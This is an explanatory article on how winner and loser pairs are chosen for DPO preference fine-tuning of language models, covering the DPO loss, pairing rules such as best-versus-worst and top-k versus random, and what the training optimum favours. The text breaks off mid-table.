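# Choosing winners and losers: how preference pairs are built for fine-tuning and what the model learns from them

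## How a model learns from pairs of its own outputs

Preference-based fine-tuning trains a generative model, most often a language model, on comparisons. Each training example contains a prompt, two outputs, and a label that marks one output as better. Training makes the better output (the winner, or "chosen" in many papers) more probable relative to the worse one (the loser, or "rejected"). Developers usually apply the method after pre-training on large amounts of text and after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Comparisons are useful where no single answer is right, as in open-ended writing, and people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one.

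The older way to reach this goal is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fit a reward model, a network that scores an output's quality, to human comparisons, and then use reinforcement learning to raise that score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a single loss computed on the pairs can replace both stages. Their method, DPO, is now widely used. According to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most popular datasets for such training now rely on a strong model to rate the outputs. With an automatic rater, a developer can sample many outputs for each prompt, and then needs a pairing rule, a procedure for choosing which outputs become winners and which become losers.

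### One prompt through the pipeline

LLM-jp-4, a family of Japanese and English models from the organisation LLM-jp, is a recent example, and the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes each step. The team began with a model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. This model is the policy, meaning the model under training, seen as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. The team sampled four responses from it for each prompt, and these form the pool. A second model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, then acted as judge and scored each response for helpfulness with a whole number from 1 to 10.

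Suppose the four scores are 9, 7, 7 and 4. The team's rule pairs the highest with the lowest, so the response with 9 is the winner, the one with 4 is the loser, and the two 7s go unused. Other rules take winners from several of the best outputs, or draw the loser at random. When several responses tied, the team picked one winner from the top group and up to two losers from the bottom group. It kept a helpfulness pair only if the top score was above 6 and the two scores were at least 2 points apart, so a prompt with scores of 8, 8, 8 and 7 yields no pair. It also discarded pairs in which one text was more than one and a half times as long as the other, so that the model would not learn to choose responses by length.

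The team built pairs for each model in the family from that model's own samples. The model with 8 billion parameters got 154,561 pairs and the one with 32 billion got 144,131. The team then ran DPO over each set twice and stopped there. Other developers use the improved model to sample a new pool for each prompt and repeat the cycle.

### From a difference in reward to a loss

The mathematics starts from a model of comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every output y to a prompt x has a reward r(x, y), and that the chance of one output winning against another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

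$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Two outputs with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If the rewards differ by 1, the output with the higher reward has a 73% chance, and if they differ by 3, it has a 95% chance. Only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt leaves these chances unchanged. The derivation of DPO depends on this.

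RLHF looks for the policy that maximizes average reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The reference model is a frozen model, normally a copy of the policy from before preference training. The penalty is a number called beta multiplied by the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. As Rafailov and colleagues explain, the penalty keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate. It also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers.

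This problem has an exact solution. The best policy takes the reference model's probability for each output, multiplies it by exp(r/beta), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where π is the policy, π_ref the reference model and Z(x) the rescaling constant. Z(x) is a sum over every possible output, which makes it very expensive to estimate. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. What is left can be computed from four log-probabilities. With y_w for the winner and y_l for the loser, it is

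$$m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right]$$

The model margin, m, is how much more the policy has raised the winner's log-probability than the loser's, relative to the reference model, multiplied by beta. The DPO loss for a pair is −log σ(m), the negative log of the Bradley–Terry probability that the winner is preferred. The loss falls as m grows.

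The gradient of the loss shows what a training step does:

$$\nabla L = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(y_w|x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l|x)\big]$$

The bracketed term sets the direction of the update, so a step against the gradient raises the winner's log-probability and lowers the loser's. The factor σ(−m) sets the weight of the pair. The weight is 0.88 at a margin of −2, where the policy has moved the wrong way, 0.5 at zero, and 0.12 at +2. Training therefore focuses mostly on pairs with negative margins, and pairs with large positive margins have little effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. The margin is measured relative to the reference model, so it can be positive even when the policy still gives the loser a higher probability than the winner.

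### One update with numbers

Suppose beta is 0.1, a common value. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes using it to train a small language model on more than 100,000 pairs. Suppose also that the reference model gives the winner a log-probability of −60 and the loser −58, which makes the loser about seven times as probable. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so the margin is 0, the loss is 0.693 and the weight is 0.5. Multiplying the weight by beta gives a force of 0.05 on each log-probability.

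If training can move the two log-probabilities freely, a step of size 20 raises the winner's by 20 × 0.05 = 1, to −59, and lowers the loser's by 1, also to −59. The margin becomes 0.1 × (1 + 1) = 0.2 and the loss drops to 0.598. The weight falls to 0.45, so the next step moves each log-probability by 0.90 instead of 1. Training continues to raise the winner and lower the loser even though the two outputs are now equally probable. For the weight to fall to 0.12, the margin has to reach 2, which at beta = 0.1 requires the winner's odds against the loser to grow by a factor of nearly 500 million. At beta = 0.5, the setting for LLM-jp-4, a factor of about 55 is enough. In this sense, a larger beta keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

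Beta limits how far the policy moves from the reference model, but it also multiplies the gradient, so a smaller beta means both a weaker limit and smaller steps. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model at several very small betas using plain gradient descent. The policy moved furthest from the reference model at beta = 0.002. It moved less at 0.01, as expected from the stronger limit, but it hardly moved at all at the smallest values. Optimisers that adapt their step size, such as AdamW, which most developers use, partly mask this effect, though Kruzhilov still found it under AdamW when beta was very small.

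In a real network, unlike in the toy update, the two outputs share parameters. The loss falls as the gap between their log-probabilities grows, so both log-probabilities can fall as long as the loser's falls faster. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call a fall in the winner's probability "likelihood displacement" and produced it with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained the model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as little as 0.01 (an average over ten runs), and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. The displacement is often harmless, because the probability goes to another wording of the same answer. But although the gradient on a pair pushes the winner's probability up and the loser's down, training can be relied on only to widen the gap between them.

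### Three quantities called "the gap"

Papers on preference data use "gap" and "margin" for at least three different things.

The score gap is the evaluator's score for the winner minus its score for the loser. In the example above it is 9 − 4 = 5, and it doesn't change during training. The model margin, m, is zero for every pair at the start of training if the policy begins as a copy of the reference model, and it changes with each update. The remaining quantity is how different the two texts are. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, measure it both by the number of token edits needed to turn one text into the other and by the difference between the log-probabilities that the reference model gives them.

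These quantities do not track one another well. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, compared score gaps with model margins on UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, and found only a weak correlation. Some pairs with a large positive model margin had a strongly negative score gap, meaning that the external reward model preferred the output labelled as the loser. A larger text difference doesn't always bring a larger score gap either. When Huang and Goyal sampled both outputs from Llama 2 7B, the texts were on average 427 edits apart and the score gap was 0.028. When they always took the winner from a stronger model and the loser from a weaker one, the texts were 542 edits apart, but the score gap was only 0.010. This is partly because they had picked the self-sampled pairs for the widest score gap among five outputs. A model can also learn differences between the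 two texts that no one meant to reward. Huang and Goyal found that the stronger model used more emojis, and that models trained on its pairs did too.

Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) point out in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* that the standard DPO loss uses the direction of a preference but ignores its strength. A pair scored 9 against 4 and a pair scored 7 against 5 both start training with a margin of zero and a weight of one half. Some variants of DPO add a term for strength, but in the standard version the score gap can affect the model only through the choice of pairs.

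The choice of pairs can have a large effect on training. *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a test with image generators, which can also be trained with DPO. Each prompt had four scored images, which give six possible pairs. Training on the pair with the widest score gap was fastest and gave the best final results. Training on the pair with the narrowest gap was slow, and training on all six fell in between.

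### Fixed data, on-policy sampling and repeated rounds

The outputs in a pair can come from models other than the one being trained. Many developers reuse a fixed dataset, collected once and often from other models. Lambert reports that for Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, for example, the developers took the winners from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and the losers from one with 0.6 billion. The alternative is on-policy data, which is sampled from the model being trained or from a very recent copy of it.

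One argument for on-policy data is coverage. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, prove that a DPO step leaves the probability of a good response unchanged if that response cannot occur in the comparisons. The result is idealised, because real networks share parameters across outputs and training on some responses also changes the probabilities of others, as likelihood displacement shows. Even in real networks, though, the loss contains no direct signal in favour of an answer that never appears in a pair. Sampling from the policy at least makes the comparisons cover the kinds of answers it produces.

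However, on-policy data become outdated as training changes the policy. The pairs for LLM-jp-4, for example, came from the policy before its first update. Iterative training addresses this by repeating the full cycle of sampling, scoring, pairing and training. In *TPMM-DPO* (2026), a model with 3 billion parameters went through three such rounds, and after each one the current policy produced new candidates for a reward model to score. Online DPO shortens the cycle to a single batch of prompts. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) sample several candidates per prompt from the current policy, form and label pairs, update the policy and repeat the process.

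Developers also have to decide whether to update the reference model between rounds. Oh and colleagues keep the original one throughout. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) uses the model that starts each round as the reference for that round. This resets every model margin to zero at the start of the round, so beta restrains drift within a round but not the total drift over many rounds.

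Fresh samples seem to help. *WildReward* (2026) reports almost no improvement for Llama 3.1 8B from pairs sampled once, and clear gains when the current policy generated new responses during training. However, the online runs used eight responses per prompt and the offline runs four, which may explain some of the difference. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) also found that iterative DPO consistently outperformed the offline version, though it requires repeatedly generating and labelling outputs. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) finds an advantage for on-policy data in both theory and experiment, but warns that existing methods may get worse with more iterations. As the policy improves, it also produces fewer bad outputs, and score gaps tend to narrow.

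None of these steps determines which two outputs from a pool should form a pair, so the pairing rule is a separate design decision. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3 8B on different pairs from the same pools of 200 samples. The model's win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, corrected for answer length, was 48.18% when the loser in each pair scored far below the winner and 34.63% when the loser scored only slightly below.

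## The main pairing rules and the comparisons they produce

Given the same pool of responses, some pairing rules produce a single pair with a very wide score gap, while others produce dozens of pairs, many with small gaps.

### A pool of ten

Suppose a developer samples ten outputs for one prompt and scores them with a reward model. Reward models use different scales, so it helps to measure each score in standard deviations from the policy's average on that prompt. If scores follow a normal distribution, the highest of ten lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the second highest 1.00 above it, and so on down. Taking these averages as the scores gives the pool

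1.54, 1.00, 0.66, 0.38, 0.12, −0.12, −0.38, −0.66, −1.00, −1.54.

Real pools are less regular. A judge that scores in whole numbers produces many ties, and a few very bad outputs can stretch the lower end of the score range. In the regular pool, though, any difference between the results comes only from the pairing rules.

| Rule | Winner | Loser | Distinct pairs | Mean gap | Smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
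| Best-versus-worst | the highest score | the lowest score | 1 | 3.08 | 3.08 |
| Top-3 versus bottom-3 | one of the three highest | one of the three lowest | 9 | 2.13 | 1.32 |
| Best-versus-random | the highest score | any of the other nine | 9 | 1.71 | 0.54 |
| Top-3 versus random | one of the three highest | any of the other seven | 21 | 1.52 | 0.28 |
| Upper half versus lower half | one of the five highest | one of the five lowest | 25 | 1.48 | 0.24 |
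| All pairs | the higher of any two | the lower of the two | 45 | 1.13 | 0.24 |
| Correct-versus-incorrect | any correct answer | any incorrect answer | 0 to 25 | varies | varies |

Each mean gap is the winners' average score minus the losers' average score. For top-3 versus random, the three highest scores average 1.067 and the other seven average −0.457, so the gap is 1.524. The number of distinct pairs is the most a rule can produce from this pool, and a developer may use all of them or draw only one or two per prompt. Drawing two outputs at random and making the higher-scoring one the winner gives the same mean gap as all pairs, 1.13, because it samples from the same 45 pairs.

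### Pairs built around the single best output

Xiao and colleagues describe best-versus-worst as the conventional rule, usually applied to five samples. An early version appeared in *West-of-N* (January 2024), which used the pairs to train reward models rather than policies. It found the best and worst outputs through a tournament, using a model that compared two outputs at a time. The resulting pairs improved the reward model about as much as adding more human feedback did. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) traces the rule to *West-of-N* and to another 2024 paper, by Yuan and colleagues, in which the language model also supplied the feedback.

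The score gap under best-versus-worst pairing depends heavily on how many outputs are sampled. For normally distributed scores, the expected gap is 1.13 standard deviations with two samples, 2.06 with four, 3.08 with ten and 3.53 with sixteen. Best-versus-worst pairing with four samples therefore gives a smaller expected gap than top-3 versus bottom-3 pairing with ten.

*LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, October 2026) uses four answers per prompt. Besides the recipe in the opening example, it describes a separate version for safety prompts, in which the judge scores from 1 to 5, the top score must be above 3, and a gap of 1 is enough. These prompts supplied less than 1% of the pairs for the smaller model. For both kinds of prompt, the judge is instructed not to penalize long or short reasoning, because the answers were sampled at three levels of reasoning effort. Higher effort often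 produced fewer pairs. For example, one set of Japanese mathematics problems gave 2,251 pairs at low effort and 478 at high effort. If the numbers of prompts were similar, longer reasoning may have made the four answers more alike in quality, so that fewer prompts passed the 2-point minimum.

*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes a recipe that also pairs the best and worst of four samples, but the winner must be longer than the loser. LLM-jp-4's recipe instead limits length differences, so two recipes with the same pairing rule can teach quite different things. For CantoneseLLM v2, two of the four answers came from a prompt that asked for an extremely detailed response, and two from the ordinary prompt. The developers ranked them by a composite of judge scores, the language of the reasoning, and the lengths of the reasoning and answer. If the top-ranked answer was not longer than the loser,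 the next-best eligible answer replaced it. A pair also needed a gap of at least 1.0 on the composite, which left 12,204 pairs for the model with 8 billion parameters.

Best-versus-random keeps the best output as the winner and draws the loser uniformly from the rest. Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RS-DPO*, tested it on pools of sixteen responses from Llama 2 7B and found that it trained a weaker model than best-versus-worst. One practical advantage is that only the best output has to be identified. Pukdee and colleagues note that finding the worst may take another round of judging, which matters more when people do the judging than when a reward model has already scored everything. In the pool of ten, the random loser has a four-in-nine chance of being above average and a one-in-nine chance of being the second-best output, only 0.54 below the winner.

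Some developers skip the random draw and pair the best output with every other one. *MPPO* (2024) describes this as the straightforward approach when a prompt has many responses. *BOPO* (2025) applies it to combinatorial optimization, where a program can compute the exact objective value of each solution. It first reduces the pool to K representative solutions, because near-identical solutions could lead to overfitting, and then pairs the best with each of the other K − 1. Pairing the best output with every other one in the full pool of ten gives nine pairs with a mean gap of 1.71, the same as for the random draw.

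Rules that always include the best output in the pair leave out most comparisons. Only nine of the 45 possible comparisons can occur, so the output at 0.66 is never compared with the one at 0.12. Pukdee and colleagues analyse this for reward models trained on such pairs. A larger pool makes the winner better and widens its gap over the loser, so each comparison carries more information, but it also concentrates comparisons near the top and leaves intermediate ones underrepresented. They recommend larger pools when labels are scarce and smaller ones when generating outputs is the bottleneck.

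### All pairs, neighbouring pairs and random pairs

At the other extreme, a developer can use every comparison in the pool. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) says that human preference data is commonly built by generating a few responses per prompt and labelling either one pair or every pair. It proposes generating a larger pool and spending a fixed labelling budget on the most informative pairs. With an exact evaluator, labelling takes almost no effort. *Preference Optimization for Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2025) describes comparing every sampled solution with every other by computed reward, so the labels cannot contradict one another.

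The number of pairs still grows with roughly the square of the pool size, from 45 with ten outputs to 2,016 with 64, and many of the added pairs are close in score. *BOPO* rejects all-pairs training because of the computation it requires and the many low-quality pairs it includes. Khaki and colleagues propose a compromise that considers all pairs but keeps only those whose score gap exceeds a threshold. In the pool of ten, requiring a gap of at least 2 standard deviations would leave six pairs.

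A developer can also pair each response only with its neighbours in the ranking. *RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (2025), which concerns reward models for role play, describes several ways to pair four responses that people have ranked A, B, C, D. The neighbour scheme uses A over B, B over C and C over D. These imply the whole order, so the scheme needs few pairs, but it makes each comparison as hard as possible. In the pool of ten, the nine gaps between neighbours total 3.08, an average of only 0.34. Small errors in the scores could reverse many of these pairs.

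The same work also shows that rules with similar names may produce different pairs. Its "best/worst" scheme uses every pair that includes A or D, which is five of the six possible pairs. In the pool of ten, this would give 17 pairs with a mean gap of 1.63, about half the gap of the usual best-versus-worst rule. *UCPO* (2025) uses "best-worst" for a single pair, but in its route-planning problem with time windows, that pair is the best route that meets the constraints and the worst one that breaks them.

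Random pairing takes the least computation. *MPPO* describes drawing two responses and ordering them by score, and traces the practice to OpenAI's 2022 work on training reward models. Oh and colleagues use uniformly random selection as a baseline for online DPO. The simplest method is to split the pool randomly into pairs, using each output once, so ten outputs give five pairs.

A tournament starts with the same random pairs, then pairs the winners with each other until one response remains. With n responses, the first round alone gives n/2 pairs and the whole tournament gives n − 1, so eight responses give four pairs or seven. The overall winner appears in three of the seven, and half of the responses appear only once, which tilts the data towards high-scoring outputs. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods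 on summaries of Reddit posts. With 64 responses from the starting model, using the whole tournament instead of the first round alone raised the trained model's win rate with an automatic judge from 68.84% to 71.08%. With eight responses already selected partly by reward, it made no useful difference (71.86% with the first round alone, 71.69% with the whole tournament).

### Correct against incorrect answers

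When a program or an answer key can check outputs, pairs can be based on correctness instead of a ranking. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024), an early example, has a model write out its reasoning and a final answer to questions with known answers, then trains it on pairs of higher-reward and lower-reward responses over several rounds. In current work on code, *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds each DPO pair from a program that passes its tests and one that fails.

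If four of the ten outputs are correct, the rule can produce 4 × 6 = 24 pairs. If all ten are correct, or none, it produces no pairs. Very easy and very hard prompts therefore drop out of the training data. A method such as KTO could still use them because it learns from individually labelled outputs.

A correctness check also doesn't measure differences in quality among correct answers. *Q-Reflector* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to judge whether an action in a phone app succeeded. It samples five responses per input and keeps at most two incorrect ones as losers. The winner needs only the right verdict, whatever the quality of the explanation before it, so a response that is right for a bad reason can still win.

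Some developers add a reward model to choose among the correct answers and among the incorrect ones. *HS-STaR* (2025) describes ranking the two groups separately and taking the top k of each, where k is the size of the smaller group. With four correct and six incorrect answers, the losers are the four incorrect answers that the reward model scores highest, and the other two go unused. This makes the losers plausible mistakes, whereas a top-k versus bottom-k rule would select the most obvious ones.

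### Winners and losers drawn from groups

Top-k versus bottom-k pairing extends best-versus-worst by taking several samples from each end of the ranking. *Aligning Generative Speech Enhancement with Perceptual Feedback* (2025) defines this rule for models that clean up recorded speech. A neural network predicts how listeners would rate each sample, then the top Z samples become winners and the bottom Z become losers, with no overlap. *EnerBridge-DPO* (2025) uses percentages instead for protein design. For one dataset, the winners came from the top 10% of each protein's mutants and the losers from the bottom 10%, paired at random. For another, the two groups each contained 30% of the mutants.

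With k = 3, the pool of ten gives nine possible pairs, or three if each output may appear only once. The mean gap is 2.13 however the developer matches the three winners with the three losers, because each output appears in the same number of pairs. This is about 30% smaller than the best-versus-worst gap, but even the closest pair is 1.32 apart.

Groups can also depend on the spacing of the scores instead of a fixed count. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) sets the share of the score range that counts as near the top or bottom. At 25% of the range in the pool of ten, the candidates for winner are the outputs at 1.54 and 1.00, and the candidates for loser are those at −1.00 and −1.54. The method then picks the most unusual of the winner candidates and the least unusual of the loser candidates. If one output scored far above the rest, it would be the only candidate for winner, whereas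 a top-k rule would still admit k − 1 others.

Pairing the upper half with the lower half uses every output in the pool. *Algorithm Discovery With LLMs* (2025) describes this split for programs that a language model writes during a search. The mean score gap is 1.48, but the outputs scoring 0.12 and −0.12 fall in opposite halves although their scores are almost equal.

Top-k versus random chooses winners selectively and losers broadly. It seems to have no founding paper. The nearest published form is in *Fine-tuning Large Language Model for Automated Algorithm Design* (2025), which calls it a "natural and intuitive method" to set a performance threshold and sample winners from above it and losers from below it. With a fixed threshold, an easy prompt may yield only winners and a hard prompt only losers, while a top-k rule selects k winners from every pool, even when all the outputs are bad.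 A minimum score like the one for LLM-jp-4 guards against this.

*g-DPO* (2025), on protein models, describes a similar split by threshold or quantile, sometimes with a fixed number of losers for each winner. It objects that this treats all outputs on the same side of the cutoff as equivalent, so the model learns little about differences among the best outputs, which are the ones that matter late in a design project. In the pool of ten, top-3 versus random can produce 21 of the 45 possible comparisons. The 24 it leaves out are the three among the winners and the 21 among the other seven outputs.

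Another weakness is that pairs at the boundary can be close. The third-best output may be paired with the fourth-best, which is only 0.28 below it. *Fine-tuning Large Language Model for Automated Algorithm Design* avoids such pairs by dividing the ranking into tiers. Its method draws a winner from one tier, skips the next tier down, and draws the loser from any tier below that. With five tiers of two outputs each, a winner from the top tier would always be at least 0.88 above its loser.

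### Drawing losers from the whole pool

"Random loser" can mean any output outside the top k or any output other than the winner. Under the second definition, a top-k output can be the loser to another top-k output. With ten outputs and k = 3, two of the nine possible losers are also in the top three, so the chance of such a pair is 2 in 9, or 22%. In general the chance is (k − 1)/(N − 1), where N is the number of outputs, so it falls to about 3% with k = 3 and a pool of 64.

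If the program keeps the labels as drawn, half of these pairs will have the lower-scoring output marked as the winner. One in nine of all pairs would then train the policy against the evaluator's ranking, and the mean gap would fall from 1.52 to 1.19. If the program swaps the labels whenever the loser has the higher score, the mean gap is 1.32. If it discards the reversed pairs, the mean gap is 1.41.

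If the pairs are ordered correctly, also drawing losers from the top k partly addresses the objection in *g-DPO*, because it adds comparisons among the best outputs. Those comparisons have gaps of 0.34, 0.54 and 0.88, so they help only if the evaluator can rank good outputs reliably. If the reward model is noisy, excluding the top k from the losers is safer.

### How large to make k

The choice of k is mainly a trade between the quality of the winners and their variety. For top-k versus random, with losers from outside the top k, the pool of ten gives these values:

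| k | Mean winner score | Mean loser score | Mean gap | Distinct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.54 | −0.17 | 1.71 | 9 |
| 2 | 1.27 | −0.32 | 1.59 | 16 |
| 3 | 1.07 | −0.46 | 1.52 | 21 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.60 | 1.49 | 24 |
| 5 | 0.74 | −0.74 | 1.48 | 25 |

At k = 1 the rule is best-versus-random, and at k = 5 it is upper half versus lower half. As k rises from 1 to 5, the average winner gets much worse, but the mean gap barely changes after k = 3 because a larger k also removes decent outputs from the losers. The mean gap is therefore a poor guide for choosing k. For example, k = 7 has the same mean gap as k = 3 by symmetry, but its average winner scores only 0.46.

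A larger k gives the developer more winners, but weaker ones. With k = 1, every pair for a prompt raises the probability of the same text, while k = 3 spreads the pairs across three texts, which helps only if those texts differ. If the top three are rewordings of one answer, the developer has accepted lower scores and gained little variety. *PepALD* (2026), on the design of ring-shaped peptides, describes removing duplicates before ranking the candidates, then selecting for diversity within the high-scoring and low-scoring groups before pairing them.

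The reliability of the scores also matters. The top output in a large pool may rank first because the reward model overrates it, and spreading the wins over several outputs limits the damage from one such error. Liu, Zhao and colleagues make a related argument that selecting the top k responses before pairing relies too heavily on the reward model, so they replace the sharp cut-off with a probability. A response with reward r passes with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest reward among the responses not yet accepted and β is a sampling setting, separate from the β in their training loss. At β = 0.5, a first pass over the pool of ten would always accept the best output, and would accept the second with probability 34%, the third with 17% and the fifth with 6%. As β approaches zero, only the best output passes, and with a very large β, every output does. They advise a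 small β when the reward model is accurate and a larger one when it is not. In their summarization tests, 0.5 gave a higher win rate than 0, 0.05 or 5.

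## What the training loss aims for under each pairing rule

The preference pairs determine which policy minimizes the DPO loss. With unlimited pairs and training, the policy would reach this optimum. Real runs stop well short of it, but the optimum shows which way a pairing rule pushes the policy and how strongly.

For any two outputs a and b, the optimum has a simple form, derived in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025):

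$$\frac{\pi^*(a|x)}{\pi^*(b|x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b|x)} \left(\frac{P(a \text{ beats } b)}{P(b \text{ beats } a)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here P is the frequency of each result in the training data. If a wins three of every four comparisons with b, the odds are 3 to 1. At beta = 1, the ratio of a's probability to b's would be three times as large under the policy as under the reference model. At beta = 0.1, it would be 3 to the power 10, or about 59,000, times as large.

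When people label the pairs, the pairing rule may not affect this target. Suppose their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, so that the better output usually wins but sometimes loses. The odds that one output beats the other depend only on the difference between their rewards, however often the pair comes up. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that the policy from the original derivation of DPO, the reference model times exp(r/beta), is then an optimum for any distribution of outputs. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) call this invariance fragile in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* because it relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption.

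When pairs come from a pool of outputs scored by a reward model, the odds that one output beats another no longer measure how much better it is. An output scored 7.1 beats one scored 7.0 every time. The optimum of the training loss then depends on how the pairing rule sorts outputs into winners and losers.

### Independent winners and losers

The cleanest case is one where a developer draws the winner from one distribution, w, and the loser from another, l, and neither draw affects the other. For this case Pan and colleagues prove that the policy at the DPO optimum is

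$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y|x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x) \left(\frac{w(y|x)}{l(y|x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

They derive it by differentiating the loss, but the pairwise formula gives a shorter derivation. The chance that a is the winner and b the loser is w(a) × l(b), and the chance of the reverse is w(b) × l(a). Dividing the first by the second gives the odds, which equal w(a)/l(a) divided by w(b)/l(b). The theorem therefore requires no assumption about how people form preferences.

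Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove the matching result for reward models, which is that with independent winners and losers, the learned reward is log(w/l) plus a constant. They also prove a converse. If a Bradley–Terry model can represent a set of preferences, then drawing winners and losers independently from some pair of distributions would produce the same preferences.

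A prompt with three possible answers shows how much the exponent matters. The losers come from the reference model, and the winners come from a distribution that favours answer A.

| Answer | Reference and losers | Winners | Ratio w/l | Optimum, beta = 1 | Optimum, beta = 0.5 | Optimum, beta = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 50% | 2.5 | 50% | 77% | 99.98% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 1.0 | 30% | 18% | 0.02% |
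| C | 50% | 20% | 0.4 | 20% | 5% | under 0.001% |

At beta = 1 the optimal policy reproduces the distribution of winners, as Pan and colleagues point out. At smaller values it produces A far more often than A appears among the winners. Half of the winners were answers other than A, but at beta = 0.1 the optimal policy almost never produces one.

The same policy also maximizes the average of log(w/l) minus beta times the KL divergence from the reference model, so log(w/l) serves as the reward does in RLHF.

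Small differences in frequency have large effects at the optimum. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) shows that, if the winners come from the reference model, only one distribution of losers leads to a given desired policy. At beta = 0.1, doubling an output's probability would require making it only about 7% rarer among the losers than in the reference model. Chance can easily produce a difference of that size. An answer that wins ten times and loses eight has a ratio of 1.25, which becomes a factor of about 9 at beta = 0.1. With a finite set of pairs, a developer should therefore not want to train all the way to the optimum.

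Pan and colleagues conclude from their formula that the quality of the winners matters more than that of the losers, and their experiments mostly support this. Where winners are rare, the ratio is small for almost any choice of losers, so two loser distributions that differ only among bad outputs lead to similar policies. This argument hardly applies to losers of higher quality. Among good outputs, where the policy puts its probability, doubling the density of losers cancels the effect of doubling the density of winners.

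### Outputs that never appear in a pair

The ratio is undefined for an output that appears in no pair. Kim and colleagues show that the loss then does not determine that output's probability. A policy can minimize the loss by getting the relative probabilities of the paired outputs right, even if it gives most of its probability to outputs outside the pairs.

Pan and colleagues prove a coverage theorem about gradient descent in this situation, treating log(π/π_ref) for each output as a number that training can adjust independently. Each step changes that number in proportion to how often the output appears in pairs, multiplied by its actual win rate minus the win rate implied by the policy's current margins. An output that wins more often than those margins imply therefore gains probability, and one that never appears gets no update. Kim and colleagues prove nearly the same theorem.

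Even in a model with one adjustable number per output, training on some outputs can change the probabilities of unseen ones, because all the probabilities must sum to one. Only the proportions among the unseen outputs stay fixed. The shared parameters of real networks matter more. Kim and colleagues took one gradient step on a single pair and measured how the probabilities of several outputs changed. The winner's probability rose, the loser's fell and those of unrelated outputs hardly changed, as the theorem predicts. But the probability of an output similar in meaning to the winner also rose, although that output was in no pair. After a step on a large set of pairs, many of the winners had become less probable, which is the likelihood displacement described earlier. Kim and colleagues attribute it partly to such similarities between outputs.

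In practice, the pairs need to cover the kinds of answers a developer wants, but not every wording. However, because its parameters are shared, the network may be unable to satisfy all the preferences at once. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that DPO then converges to a compromise, weighted by how often the data compare each pair of outputs. Even with unlimited data and labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, this compromise can reverse the order of two outputs or leave the policy worse than before training. The pairing rule determines the weights, so it can change what a real network learns even when people provide the labels and the ideal target is the same under every pairing rule.

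### A derivation for top-k winners and random losers

The density-ratio theorem of Pan and colleagues also gives a target for top-k versus random, although they do not derive it themselves. The derivation below assumes that no two outputs have the same score, that the pool comes from a base distribution (normally the policy itself), and that the loser is a fresh sample from the same distribution.

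Let q be an output's score quantile, the fraction of the base distribution that scores below it. An output at q = 0.9 beats 90% of what the model produces. In a pool of N, each of the other N − 1 outputs beats it with probability 1 − q, so the number that do follows a binomial distribution. The output is in the top k if at most k − 1 others beat it. Any of the N outputs in the pool could be the one at q, which gives a factor of N, and the developer picks each of the top k with probability 1/k. Relative to the base distribution, the density of winners at q is therefore

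$$\frac{w(q)}{l(q)} = \frac{N}{k}\,P\big(\mathrm{Binomial}(N-1,\,1-q) \le k-1\big)$$

For k = 1 every other output has to score lower, and the ratio is N q^(N−1). With N = 10, the formula gives these values:

| Score quantile q | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
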